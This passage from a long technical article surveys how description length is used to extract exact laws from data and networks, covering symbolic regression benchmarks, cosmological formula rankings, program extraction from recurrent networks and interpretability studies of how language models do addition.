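This is a looser use of description length than the AI Physicist's. It counts symbols and leaves out the bits needed to encode the data. Like a node count, it gives 2 and 1.9997 the same score. Its successes are evidence that short descriptions are a good place to look for a law, but not evidence about snapping.

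Yu and colleagues tested their method and 16 others on two benchmarks, one of 119 Feynman formulas and one of 14 equations from Steven Strogatz's textbook on dynamical systems. Averaged over four noise levels, their method recovered 33.9% of the Feynman formulas and 66.8% of the Strogatz equations. That is about 50 of the 133, compared with about 35 for AI Feynman 2.0, the next best method overall.

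| Noise | MDLformer search, Feynman | AI Feynman 2.0, Feynman | MDLformer search, Strogatz | AI Feynman 2.0, Strogatz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.9% | 57.3% | 67.9% | 28.2% |
| 0.001 | 34.2% | 33.7% | 73.2% | 22.1% |
| 0.01 | 32.0% | 13.9% | 62.9% | 9.3% |
| 0.1 | 28.8% | 0.8% | 62.9% | 2.2% |

Without noise, AI Feynman 2.0 is well ahead on the Feynman formulas. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its rules for splitting formulas, which its designers based on that same set, and say the rules break down when the data are noisy.

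A recovery rate of 0.8% at noise 0.1 is hard to reconcile with the 73 formulas out of 100 that Udrescu and colleagues report at noise 10^−1. The two tests seem to measure noise differently. Udrescu and colleagues added errors of the same absolute size to every formula's output, while Yu and colleagues describe their highest level as an intensity of 10%. For a formula with outputs around 50, an error of 0.1 is only 0.2%, so the figure of 73 doesn't show robustness to 10% errors. The difference in noise measures probably explains part of the gap, but neither paper gives enough information to tell how much.

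The estimated length can also mislead the search. The method did not find E = μ√(Bx² + By² + Bz²), for example. At the steps that required squaring a component or taking the root of the sum, the network gave between 13% and 67% of the possible moves a lower estimated length than the correct one. Yu and colleagues suspect that squares and roots change the distribution of the numbers too much for the network's estimates to remain reliable.

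They also tried 122 data sets with no known formula. Their method explained on average 63% of the variation in new data with formulas of about 30 symbols, while Operon, a genetic-programming tool, explained 79% with about 66 symbols. Both methods are on the Pareto frontier. Without known formulas to check against, these results are evidence about useful compression but can't show exact recovery.

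### From a recurrent network to a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, try to write out the algorithm a trained network has learned. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), produces a short Python program.

The networks are recurrent, meaning they read a list one item at a time and carry an internal record, the hidden state, from each item to the next. One function computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current item, and another computes the output from the hidden state. The tasks are simple operations on lists of integers or bits, such as adding two binary numbers or summing the last five entries. For each task, MIPS searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right.

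The weights of such a network usually look random, even if the algorithm involves only whole numbers. One can stretch or rotate the hidden state and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate without changing any output, and training ends up at an arbitrary member of this family of equivalent networks. A weight that is exactly 1 in one member may be 0.7316 in another, so a search for weights close to integers would miss it. This difficulty did not arise in the AI Physicist's ball worlds, where the collapsed network's coefficients connected observed positions directly and had only one possible value. MIPS first transforms the network into a standard form that has as many zeros and ones as possible.

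For the task of summing the last five numbers, MIPS without the transformation extracted a program with five variables, starting values such as 198, −11 and 483, and update rules that mix the variables together. This program is close to unreadable, even though all its numbers are integers. After the transformation, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up.

After transforming the network, MIPS rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer, without calculating description length. A fixed tolerance is quick and easy to apply, but it doesn't depend on how rounding affects the predictions. In the AI Physicist's ball worlds, a tolerance of 0.01 would have deleted the slowest springs.

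MIPS can do this because its tasks have exact answers. Michaud and colleagues count a task as solved only if the final program is right on every test example, so a harmful rounding shows up as a failure. This check doesn't work for noisy measurements because no formula fits them exactly, so a rule is needed to weigh lost accuracy against simplicity.

### Reading integers from the hidden state

Even with rounded weights, the hidden state is a list of decimals. Michaud and colleagues found that in many networks these decimals fall on a regular grid, which suggests that the network uses them to store integers. Suppose a one-number hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are multiples of 1.5, so each value is 0.2 plus 1.5 times an integer (1, 2, 4 and 5). MIPS finds the spacing with a version of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, extended to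 grids in several dimensions.

In a real network the values are slightly off the grid, and the algorithm has to ignore small remainders. How small depends on the network, so MIPS tries many thresholds and keeps the grid with the shortest description. The description consists of the integers and the errors left over after rebuilding the hidden states from them. Their formula, with a precision floor of 0.0001 and logarithms to base 2, gives these lengths for three possible spacings in the example:

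| Spacing | Integers | Bits for the integers | Bits for the errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15, 30, 60, 75 | 41.9 | 0 | 41.9 |
| 1.5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 5.6 | 55.5 | 61.1 |

A spacing of 0.1 fits all four points exactly but needs larger integers than necessary, while a spacing of 3 has smaller integers but misses two of the points by 1.5. A fixed tolerance could rule out the spacing of 3, but it could not choose between spacings of 0.1 and 1.5, because both fit exactly.

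Other networks store bits. In the network for binary addition, about 10,000 hidden states fall into four tight clusters, which two bits can encode. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters with 00, 01, 10 and 11 and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In that labelling, one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry. The extracted program takes the two input digits and the current carry. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and sets the next carry to 1 if at least two of them are. This is a ripple-carry adder, the binary form of the method schoolchildren learn for adding decimal numbers.

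Once the hidden states are integers or bits, the network's two functions become lookup tables. MIPS looks for formulas that reproduce the tables, using linear fits with rounded coefficients or the brute-force search from AI Feynman. It then inserts the formulas into a Python loop.

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's language model current in January 2024, solved 30 when given examples and asked for code. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues had dropped every task for which training failed to produce a perfect network, so the result shows that MIPS could extract a correct program from about half of a set of small networks already known to work perfectly.

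Some of the failures come from noise in the hidden states, which puts a few wrong integers in the lookup tables. A person can often still see the intended rule, but the search for an exact formula fails. In other cases, such as the task of reporting which number has occurred most often so far, the network represents information with continuous quantities instead of integers, so there is no grid to find.

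The great advantage of a program on integers over a network is that one can prove things about it. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that their extracted adder is correct for any two binary numbers, including ones far longer than the test examples. They did this by hand for one program and would like to automate it. They present the work as a step towards the provably safe AI systems that Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called for in *Provably safe systems* (2023). The proof covers the program and not the network it came from, so the guarantee is useful only to someone willing to run the program in place of the network.

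### Charging a network for every weight

MIPS uses description length in places. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) apply the full minimum description length criterion to recurrent networks in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. Regularization is the usual name for a penalty that discourages a network from memorising its training data. The two standard penalties are L1, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2, proportional to the sum of their squares.

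The standard L1 and L2 penalties favour small weights, but a small weight need not be simple, and one with enough digits could in principle store the entire training text. Abudy and colleagues instead write every weight as a fraction and count the bits needed to encode its sign, numerator and denominator. Their code for 0.1, or 1/10, is shorter than their code for 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, whereas L1 and L2 penalise 0.1 more. The total length also includes the encoding of each unit and connection in the network. The code is prefix-free for numerators and denominators, so it avoids the shortcut that Wu and Tegmark took with their approximate lengths.

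Such a code rules out gradient descent. If a weight moves from 1/10 to 0.1001, it becomes 1001/10,000 and its code length jumps, which leaves no slope for the training algorithm to follow. Wu and Tegmark's code length for a decimal does have a slope, but it always points towards zero, not towards a nearby fraction, so their program had to try fractions after training.

Abudy and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. A run could take up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores, while their runs with gradient descent finished in under an hour on a personal computer. As remedies, they suggest faster hardware and software for this kind of search, and smooth approximations to the bit count that still favor simple weights.

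### Six small languages

The networks had to predict the next symbol in strings from six artificial languages. In one, every string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, which requires counting. Another adds an equal run of c's. Dyck-1 consists of correctly matched brackets of one kind. Dyck-2 has two kinds, so the network must track which kind was opened last. The other two are nested sums like ((1+1)+1) and a toy fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

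Nur Lan and colleagues (2022) had earlier used MDL to train networks that learned several such languages perfectly, though the search failed on Dyck-2. In 2024 Lan and colleagues tested the LSTM, a standard recurrent design, on the language of a's and b's. They found that a perfect set of weights existed and was a minimum under MDL but not under L1 or L2. Lan and several of the same colleagues also worked on the 2025 study.

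Abudy and colleagues seeded the starting population with a network known to be correct, to separate the choice of objective from the difficulty of the search. With a good objective, the search should either keep that network or find one at least as good. Each run used 500 training strings. The last four columns of the table show how far the chosen network's data bits exceeded the theoretical minimum on test strings.

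| Language | Model bits, correct network | Model bits, chosen by MDL | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 139 | 139 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 241 | 241 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 967 | 431 | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
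| Toy English | 870 | 414 | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

MDL has the smallest gap for every language. The negative figure for nested sums is possible because the test strings are a finite sample of the language. With the other objectives, the search replaced the correct network with larger ones that fitted the training strings better but the test strings worse.

Part of the advantage comes from letting the search change the network's structure, which L1 and L2 do not directly penalise. When Abudy and colleagues let the search change only weights and biases, all four objectives stayed within 0.2% of the optimum on the two counting languages. The gaps on Dyck-2 and toy English remained large with L2 and with no penalty.

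Abudy and colleagues also trained three correct networks further by gradient descent. Test results got worse with L1, with L2 and without any penalty, though without a penalty they changed by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The weights changed far more than the predictions. For Dyck-1, the description of the weights grew from 148 bits to about 5,000 because training turned simple fractions into long decimals. This is the reverse of snapping, and it suggests why a trained network can be very accurate without containing a single exact number. They tried only one strength each for L1 and L2 in these runs, and a weaker penalty might have worsened the results less.

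### When the shorter network is the wrong one

Abudy and colleagues' figures for Dyck-2 and toy English do not support their conclusion that only MDL behaved as a good objective should, replacing a correct network only with one at least as good. On Dyck-2, the search replaced the correct 579-bit network with one of 327 bits. This saved 252 model bits and added only about 9 data bits on the training strings, so it clearly improved the MDL score. But the new network is 2.0% above the optimum on test strings.

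The correct network was somewhat longer than necessary. When the search could change only weights and biases, it found a 490-bit network that predicts just as well. The 327-bit approximation still has a total description length about 154 bits lower, so the search followed the rule correctly in choosing it.

More data would eventually reverse the decision. If the approximation's extra data bits grow in proportion to the number of strings, the 490-bit network would have the shorter total description at about 19 times the original amount of data, or roughly 9,300 strings. With 500 strings, the rare cases that distinguish the true grammar from the approximation add too few bits to offset the longer description of a more complicated network.

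The result for Toy English is more troubling. The chosen network is 456 bits shorter than the correct one and also fits the training strings slightly better, by 0.8 bits, so no other weighting of model bits against data bits would have selected the correct network. Yet the chosen network gives zero probability to at least one symbol that occurs in the test strings. Strictly, its test score is infinitely bad, and the figure of 2.0% is finite only because Abudy and colleagues replaced zero probabilities with very small ones.

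They defend such approximations by arguing that some of the networks MDL selects still implement a counter or a stack, and so follow the rule even if their probabilities are slightly off. That may be true of some of them, but a network that treats a grammatical continuation as impossible gets part of the grammar wrong. They built their correct network for toy English by hand, and a shorter correct one may exist. For MDL to select it on these 500 strings, it would have to take no more than 413 bits, less than half the length of theirs.

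## The statistical view: a description length is only as good as its code

The projects described so far count bits by different rules. The AI Physicist fixes a precision floor, the MDLformer search counts only symbols, and Abudy and colleagues count the digits of fractions. Statisticians who use MDL treat such rules as assumptions about the world. A code length of L bits amounts to a prior probability of 2^−L, so the rule for encoding formulas determines which formulas to expect, and the rule for counting error bits determines a noise model. If a researcher can defend both choices, minimising the total is the same as maximising posterior probability. Rough bit counts still have a minimum, but the theorems about MDL may not apply to it.

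### Exhaustive Symbolic Regression

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira, 2022) replaced the usual random search with a complete one. Its program, ESR, generates every formula in one variable with up to ten nodes. Eight symbols (the variable, a free parameter, inverse, plus, minus, times, divide and power) give 5.2 million formulas. Many are the same function written differently, so only about 120,000 need fitting.

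On a benchmark with 100,000 noiseless points, ESR found y = θ₁θ₀^(x²), with θ₀ = 0.6065 and θ₁ = 0.3989. These values are very close to 1/√e and 1/√(2π), the constants of the standard bell curve, and Desmond reports that using the exact constants reduced the error to rounding level. Four of the five other programs tested did not find this formula. Neither constant is rational, so the AI Physicist's rules would have left both as decimals.

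ESR ranks its formulas by a description length with four parts. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, equal to 1.44 bits.

- The data part is −log P, where P is the probability of the data under the formula with its best-fitting parameters.
- The symbols take k log n, for k nodes of n different kinds.
- Each whole number c that arises when the program simplifies a formula takes log c.
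- Each fitted parameter θ takes log(|θ|/Δ) + log 2, which states how many steps of size Δ it lies from zero, and its sign.

The data determine the step size Δ. Rounding a parameter to the nearest step adds IΔ²/24 nats to the data part on average. Here I is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. The best compromise is Δ = √(12/I), so the length of a parameter grows by the usual ½ log N for N data points. (The published total leaves out the half a nat per parameter that rounding then adds.)

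AI Feynman 2.0 instead encodes every decimal to a precision of 2^−30, regardless of data quality. Bartlett and colleagues object that this makes the description lengths essentially arbitrary and penalises decimals far too heavily relative to integers.

### The expansion of the universe

The standard cosmological model predicts how fast the universe was expanding at any time in its past. Astronomers measure that time by redshift, z, the fraction by which expansion has stretched the light on its way to us. With x = 1 + z, the Friedmann equation gives the square of the expansion rate as θ₀ + θ₁x³, where the constant term comes from dark energy and the cubic term from matter. Bartlett and colleagues searched for a better formula with ESR, using the measured distances of 1,590 supernovae.

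| Formula | Data | Symbols | Parameters | Total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀x^x | 706.18 | 6.93 | 5.11 | 718.22 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x³ (Friedmann) | 701.85 | 12.48 | 8.81 | 723.13 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x^θ₂, with θ₂ = 2.73 | 701.64 | 11.27 | 12.19 | 725.10 |

The Friedmann equation came 37th. The top formula, θ₀x^x, led it by 4.91 nats, or odds of 136 to 1. On a smaller set of 32 measurements based on ageing galaxies, 38 formulas did better than the Friedmann equation, and the best of them led it by 7.12 nats, or odds of 1,240 to 1.

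No theory of gravity gives a reason to expect x^x, and Bartlett and colleagues suspect that its success is a coincidence. Matter makes up about a third of the universe's energy, and if the share were exactly a third, the x^x formula and the Friedmann equation would agree up to the z² term. With the fitted parameters, their expansion rates differ by 0.2% today and by 10% at z = 1, but at z = 2 the rate from x^x is 67% higher. Most of the supernovae lie below z = 1, so the data can't rule out the Friedmann equation. Other formulas also score better than the Friedmann equation in simulations where it is true, if the measurements are as few and imprecise as those from the ageing galaxies.

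The last two rows of the table show the effect of a snap. Replacing the fitted exponent 2.73 with 3 worsens the fit by 0.21 nats but shortens the whole description by 1.97 nats. With AI Feynman's fixed precision, the same replacement would save about 29 bits, or 20 nats, on the exponent alone. The integer gives a shorter description under both codes, but the saving is about a tenth as large when the code takes its precision from the data.

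The ranking also depends on the published uncertainties of the distances. The better formulas miss the measurements by slightly less than expected, as if the uncertainties were about 6% too large. Shrinking them all by that amount would cut the lead of x^x from 4.9 nats to about 4.4, so x^x would still lead.

### Parameters smaller than their own precision

ESR's formula for a parameter's length, log(|θ|/Δ) + log 2, is negative when |θ| is less than half the step Δ, so a useless parameter would shorten the description. Bartlett and colleagues avoid this with a rule from Rissanen. Whenever |θ| is smaller than Δ, they set the parameter to zero, recompute the fit and count one parameter fewer.

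They say this generally has little effect on the total, because the data barely distinguish such a parameter from zero. That is true of very small parameters, but in a formula with one parameter, the standard error is 1/√I, so Δ is about 3.5 standard errors. A parameter 3.4 standard errors from zero would pass most significance tests. Deleting it adds about 5.8 nats to the data part and saves only 0.7 on the parameter. In a formula with several parameters, refitting the others may recover some of the loss, but the rule can still delete a term whose removal increases the total description length. Rounding to the nearest step would be safer, because it would set a parameter to zero only within about 1.7 standard errors, adding at most 1.5 nats to the data part.

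*Constraining dark matter halo profiles with symbolic regression* (Martín, Yasin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to simulated clusters of galaxies and extends the code to many objects that share one law. The total includes the formula's symbols once, and each cluster's parameters separately unless a parameter has the same value in every cluster, in which case it is included only once. This could identify universal numbers such as the exponent 2 in the standard formula for a cluster's density.

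### One formula under two sets of operators

The length of a formula depends on which symbols the user allows. Desmond's example is the tangent. If tan is allowed, tan x has two nodes of two kinds and takes 2 bits. Otherwise one has to write it as sin x / cos x, which has five nodes of four kinds and takes 10 bits.

The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff and Kolmogorov discovered independently in the 1960s, limits how much the choice of general programming language can change the length of the shortest description. A program in language B will run in language A with an interpreter for B in front of it. The shortest description in A is therefore longer than the shortest in B by at most the interpreter's length, which doesn't depend on the data. This difference hardly matters if the descriptions run to millions of bits. But an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits, so the theorem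 doesn't help when the description lengths of two formulas differ by seven bits.

The languages used in symbolic regression usually lack even this guarantee. ESR's formulas can't define tan once and then reuse it, so if tan isn't in the operator set, each occurrence makes the description longer, and the total extra length has no upper limit.

Changing the operators can reverse the supernova result. If the user replaces the power symbol with exp, log and cube, x^x becomes exp(x log x), and the winning formula then has seven nodes of five kinds. The Friedmann equation shrinks from nine nodes to six. The other parts of the totals stay the same.

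| Formula | Symbols, original set | Total | Symbols, new set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀x^x | 6.9 | 718.2 | 11.3 | 722.6 |
| θ₀ + θ₁x³ | 12.5 | 723.1 | 9.7 | 720.3 |

The Friedmann equation now leads by more than 2 nats. A complete search with the new operators might find formulas that beat both, but the choice of operators alone determines which of these two ranks higher. The new set isn't unusual, since Desmond describes an application to the early universe that uses exp, log and cube.

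### Learning the prior from published equations

If a code amounts to a prior, one can choose the prior openly. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo derive their prior from a collection of published formulas. They count how often each operation (plus, times, sine and so on) occurs, and assign probabilities to new formulas so that both the average counts and their spread match the collection. Operations that scientists seldom use therefore take more bits to encode. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo admit that this choice of prior is in a sense arbitrary, but it is explicit, so others can criticise it. The choice also matters less as data accumulate, because the evidence from the data grows with N while the prior's contribution stays fixed.

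They compared their program with PySR, a popular genetic search that picks a formula from the Pareto frontier by a version of the elbow rule. In one test the true formula was a constant, y = 31, with added noise. The Bayesian program found the constant every time, while PySR chose a much more complex formula for all twelve combinations of sample size and noise level. A constant is the simplest formula, so it sits at the end of the frontier, where the elbow rule can never select it.

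Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2023), in *Priors For Symbolic Regression*, find two weaknesses in this approach. First, it counts operations but ignores their arrangement, so sin(x₀) + sin(x₁) and sin(sin(x₀ + x₁)) receive the same prior, though a physicist would expect the sum far more often than the nested sine. Second, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's approximation leaves out the range of values that each parameter might take before anyone sees the data. Making that range ten times wider lowers a formula's log-probability by 2.3 nats per parameter without changing the fit, which can change the ranking of formulas with different numbers of parameters.

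To capture how symbols are arranged, Bartlett and colleagues trained a simple language model on 161 scientific equations. The model assigns each symbol a probability based on the operation directly above it in the tree. When they used this prior in place of k log n on the supernova data, every formula containing x^x dropped out of the top four. The Friedmann equation, which was not among the 161, rose to fourth place, 1.72 nats behind the top formula.

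The learned prior favours dividing by a parameter over multiplying by a parameter, for no physical reason. On five standard test functions with heavy noise, plain k log n usually did better than the learned prior. When the true function was √x, for example, the learned prior often ranked it only third, probably because powers are more common than square roots in the training equations.

With very little data, the choice of formula depends almost entirely on the prior. Physicists have only three useful numbers for testing theories of inflation, a brief burst of expansion just after the Big Bang. *Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) uses them to search for the energy function that drove inflation, once with k log n as the prior and once with a language model. Desmond reports that with k log n the top-ranked function was exp(−exp(exp(exp φ))), which has only six nodes of three kinds but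 is unlikely to follow from any sensible theory. With a language model trained on published theories of inflation, the search instead favoured θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²) for one set of operators and θ₀φ^(θ₁/φ) for another.

### Keeping several formulas

A Bayesian can keep all the formulas, giving each a probability proportional to e^−L, where L is its description length in nats. In the supernova results, the four formulas ranked after x^x have description lengths only 0.8 to 1.8 nats longer, so x^x has at most 41% of the probability, and counting the rest of the list lowers its share further.

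Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say that real data sets usually allow several quite different formulas with similar description lengths, a collection known as a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film of contradictory testimonies. They recommend drawing many formulas in proportion to their probabilities and averaging the predictions. For the supernovae, the leading formulas would agree closely at low redshift and diverge beyond z = 1. A user could then see where the data no longer constrain the answer, which quoting x^x alone would hide.

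Averaging suits prediction better than the search for exact laws, because an average over formulas with exponents of 2.73 and 3 has no single exact exponent. But averaging also gives a probability that the exponent is 3, which is more informative than the decision to snap alone. Few programs provide such probabilities. *Are you sure?* (Reuter and Olivetti de Franca, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that uncertainty is still underexplored and says this limits the use of symbolic regression in real decisions.

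### What Barron and Cover proved

MDL has a reputation for provably avoiding overfitting. Much of the support for this comes from a 1991 paper by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover on estimating probability distributions. They assume a list of candidate distributions, each with a code length fixed in advance, and independent observations from one true distribution. If the true distribution is on the list, then with probability one MDL selects it from some sample size onwards.

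They also show how quickly the selected distribution approaches the truth, under a slightly stricter condition on the code lengths. The rate depends on the best compromise on the list between a short code and closeness to the truth. This is the smallest sum, over all candidates, of the code length divided by N plus the distance from the truth in bits per observation. If the true law is on the list and takes 60 bits, this sum is at most 0.06 bits for a sample of 1,000.

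The chance that one particular wrong formula describes the data in k fewer bits than the true formula is at most 2^−k. But a search tries millions of formulas, and one of them may do this by chance. If each wrong formula's total also includes the L bits needed to describe the formula itself, the chance that any of these totals falls k bits below the true formula's data bits is at most 2^−k times the sum of all the 2^−L. By the Kraft inequality, this sum is at most one, so counting the model bits keeps the chance at or below 2^−k however many formulas the search tries.

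Heuristic codes break these conditions in several ways. The sum is infinite for Wu and Tegmark's integer lengths, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their rule for errors also implies a noise model that matches few instruments. Above the precision floor, an error between 0.01 and 0.1 is about as probable as one between 0.1 and 1. The theorem also concerns the shortest description on the whole list, whereas a genetic search or a sequence of snaps examines only some of the candidates.

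ESR comes much closer but still doesn't meet all the conditions. Its code doesn't specify which n symbols a formula uses, but this is harmless because the repair, one bit for each of the eight available symbols, would add the same 8 bits to every formula. A more serious gap is that the parameter lengths leave out the bits that mark where a number ends. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it penalises parameters slightly less than a real code would. But with Rissanen's standard code for integers, the missing part is about 4 nats per parameter for the values in the supernova table. The Friedmann equation has one more parameter than θ₀x^x, so its deficit would grow from 4.9 nats to more than 8.

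The theorem guarantees that MDL will select the true formula only in the long run, and only if that formula is on the list. Even a perfect code would not extend this guarantee to a given data set. If every candidate is badly wrong, the bound is too loose to predict which one MDL will select.

### Short formulas that nobody would believe

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity* that a formula's length is a poor guide to its physical plausibility. They show two formulas that a symbol count cannot distinguish, because each has 20 symbols. The formulas explain 98.4% and 98.0% of the variation in the same test data. The slightly more accurate one puts a cotangent inside a sine inside another sine, while the other adds up an exponential, a square, a cosine and a straight line.

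Their alternative, the Effective Information Criterion, measures roughly how many significant digits a formula loses when every step of the calculation is rounded slightly. Each operation adds its own rounding error and passes on the errors of its inputs, multiplied by how sensitive the result is to each input. The criterion is the base-10 logarithm of the largest amplification anywhere in the formula. For example, 10,000x − 9,999x equals x but loses about four digits, because the result is some 10,000 times smaller than the numbers being subtracted. The idea comes from the time when physicists checked their laws with slide rules that gave three or four digits, a check that an unstable formula would have failed.

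Yu and colleagues applied the criterion to 133 known formulas from physics and dynamical systems and to the output of 17 search programs. The known formulas typically score below 1. PySR and the MDLformer search both score about 2, although the MDLformer search is guided by estimated description lengths and its formulas are about as short as the true ones. The researchers also asked 108 volunteers with a background in science or engineering to compare pairs of formulas with similar length and accuracy but very different scores. The volunteers found the more stable formula easier to interpret in 69.8% of 870 comparisons.

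That is evidence about what people find readable, and it doesn't show that stable formulas are more often true. The criterion also depends on how one writes a formula, since x and ln(exp x) get different scores. It would not have helped with the supernovae, because its definition gives θ₀x^x a score below 0.7 at redshifts up to 2, well within the range of real laws. The criterion can catch numerically fragile formulas, but x^x is implausible because physicists almost never meet it, which a prior learned from equations can express.

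### When a crude code is good enough

Researchers who snap networks can accept most of these criticisms and reply that their margins are much larger. In the AI Physicist's gravity world, snapping shortened the description by about 160 bits. Part of that saving came from the very fine precision floor of 2^−32, but with a floor of 10^−7, close to the size of the actual errors, snapping would still save about 90 bits on the coefficients. Any reasonable code would give those data a shorter description with 2 than with 1.9999999, so the reply is right in such cases.

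It doesn't extend to the astrophysical results, where a few nats separate the leading formulas and a different set of operators can change which one wins. It also doesn't cover mistakes in the noise model. An awkward choice of operators adds a fixed number of bits to a given formula, but a wrong noise model can add bits for every data point. An error of 0.1 bits per point in the difference between two formulas adds up to 100 bits over 1,000 points.

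Large margins can also mislead when the candidates don't include a short version of the truth. Abudy and colleagues designed their code much more carefully than Wu and Tegmark did, but on toy English it still favored, by more than 450 bits, a network that got part of the grammar wrong.

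## The interpretability objection: a short formula can misdescribe the network

Interpretability researchers object that a formula can have the shortest total description and still misdescribe the network it came from, because the sum of model bits and data bits includes no term for the network. This objection would hold even if the code and the noise model were perfect and the formula were exactly the true law.

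A misdescription hardly matters to someone who plans to discard the network and run the formula, as with the verified adder that MIPS extracted, but it matters a great deal to someone who keeps running the network and relies on the formula to predict what it will do. The network may give different outputs from the formula on untested inputs, as with the falling stone. It may also produce the same outputs but compute them differently, which affects what happens when an input is unusual or when someone retrains part of the network.

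### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a simplified network can differ from the original. The study trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of matched brackets of 20 kinds, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, a step that compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position and draws information mainly from the best matches.

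Friedman and colleagues then simplified these lists, in one version by keeping only the few directions along which the lists vary most, a standard step for plotting what a network represents. With four dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The four dimensions captured coarse facts, such as whether a bracket sits at an odd or even depth, but not the finer detail the network needs for harder strings.

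Another simplification by Friedman and colleagues instead made the network slightly more accurate on strings nested deeper than any in training. It made the network put all its attention on the single best match rather than spreading it, which is closer to the ideal bracket-matching algorithm. The original network got only about 75% of the predictions on these deeper strings right. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated the original, and snapping a network to an exact law carries the same risk.

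The pattern also appeared in larger networks that Friedman and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention component at a time and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. For words that had already occurred in the function, simplifying one of the components left the prediction unchanged 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% of the time on other programming languages. The gap between Java and the other languages was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text. No gap appeared on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

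None of these simplifications used description length, but using it would not have prevented the first failure. If the discarded dimensions change almost no predictions on familiar inputs, keeping them barely shortens the encoding of that data, and any code that needs extra bits to describe them will be shorter without them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows what dropping dimensions can lose in a small example, a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping the two strongest directions was enough for the network to identify the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

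### What a language model does with a + b

Addition is a clearer test because nobody disputes what the shortest description of the data is. The formula a + b has three symbols, takes about 5 bits under Desmond's scheme, and matches a model's answer on every sum the model gets right.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the corresponding computation inside four language models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J. They replaced the output of one internal component at a time with its output on a different problem and measured how far the model's answer shifted. The components with large effects form a circuit. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on how strongly the model favours the correct answer.

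About 200 neurons in each of the later layers of Llama3-8B, or 3,200 in total, were enough for each arithmetic operation. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One neuron, for example, is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond when an operand is even or falls in a certain interval. Many such small increases add up to the right answer, and Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

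Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching neurons off. Disabling all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on the problems that fit its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The drop was partial mainly because each problem draws on several heuristics. They caution that people chose the categories of heuristic, and that the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single unit, so models that read digit by digit may work differently.

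Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, later examined two of the same models and a newer Llama, and found something much closer to an algorithm. These models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as angles on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. For 37 + 45, the circle of period 10 gives 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 turns, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 82. The circle of period 100 gives 0.37 + 0.45 = 0.82 of a turn, which is the position of 82.

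Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that GPT-J uses this structure by replacing its internal state for one operand with their nine-term fit. The replacement restored 7.21 units of the correct answer's score, compared with 8.34 for the model's unsimplified state. The fit did worse on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where a generic summary of the same size beat it. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle of period 2. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also argues for more structure than a bag of heuristics, citing separate circuits for the hundreds, tens and units digits. Intervening on one circuit mainly changes its own digit.

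The compact account doesn't carry over to every model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a small set of internal directions that control the answer in Gemma4-12B-it. The directions that best match the repeating circles recovered only 23% of that control in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. Both models can add, so a + b describes what they are meant to compute equally well, but an explanation of one model's internals would be largely wrong about the other's.

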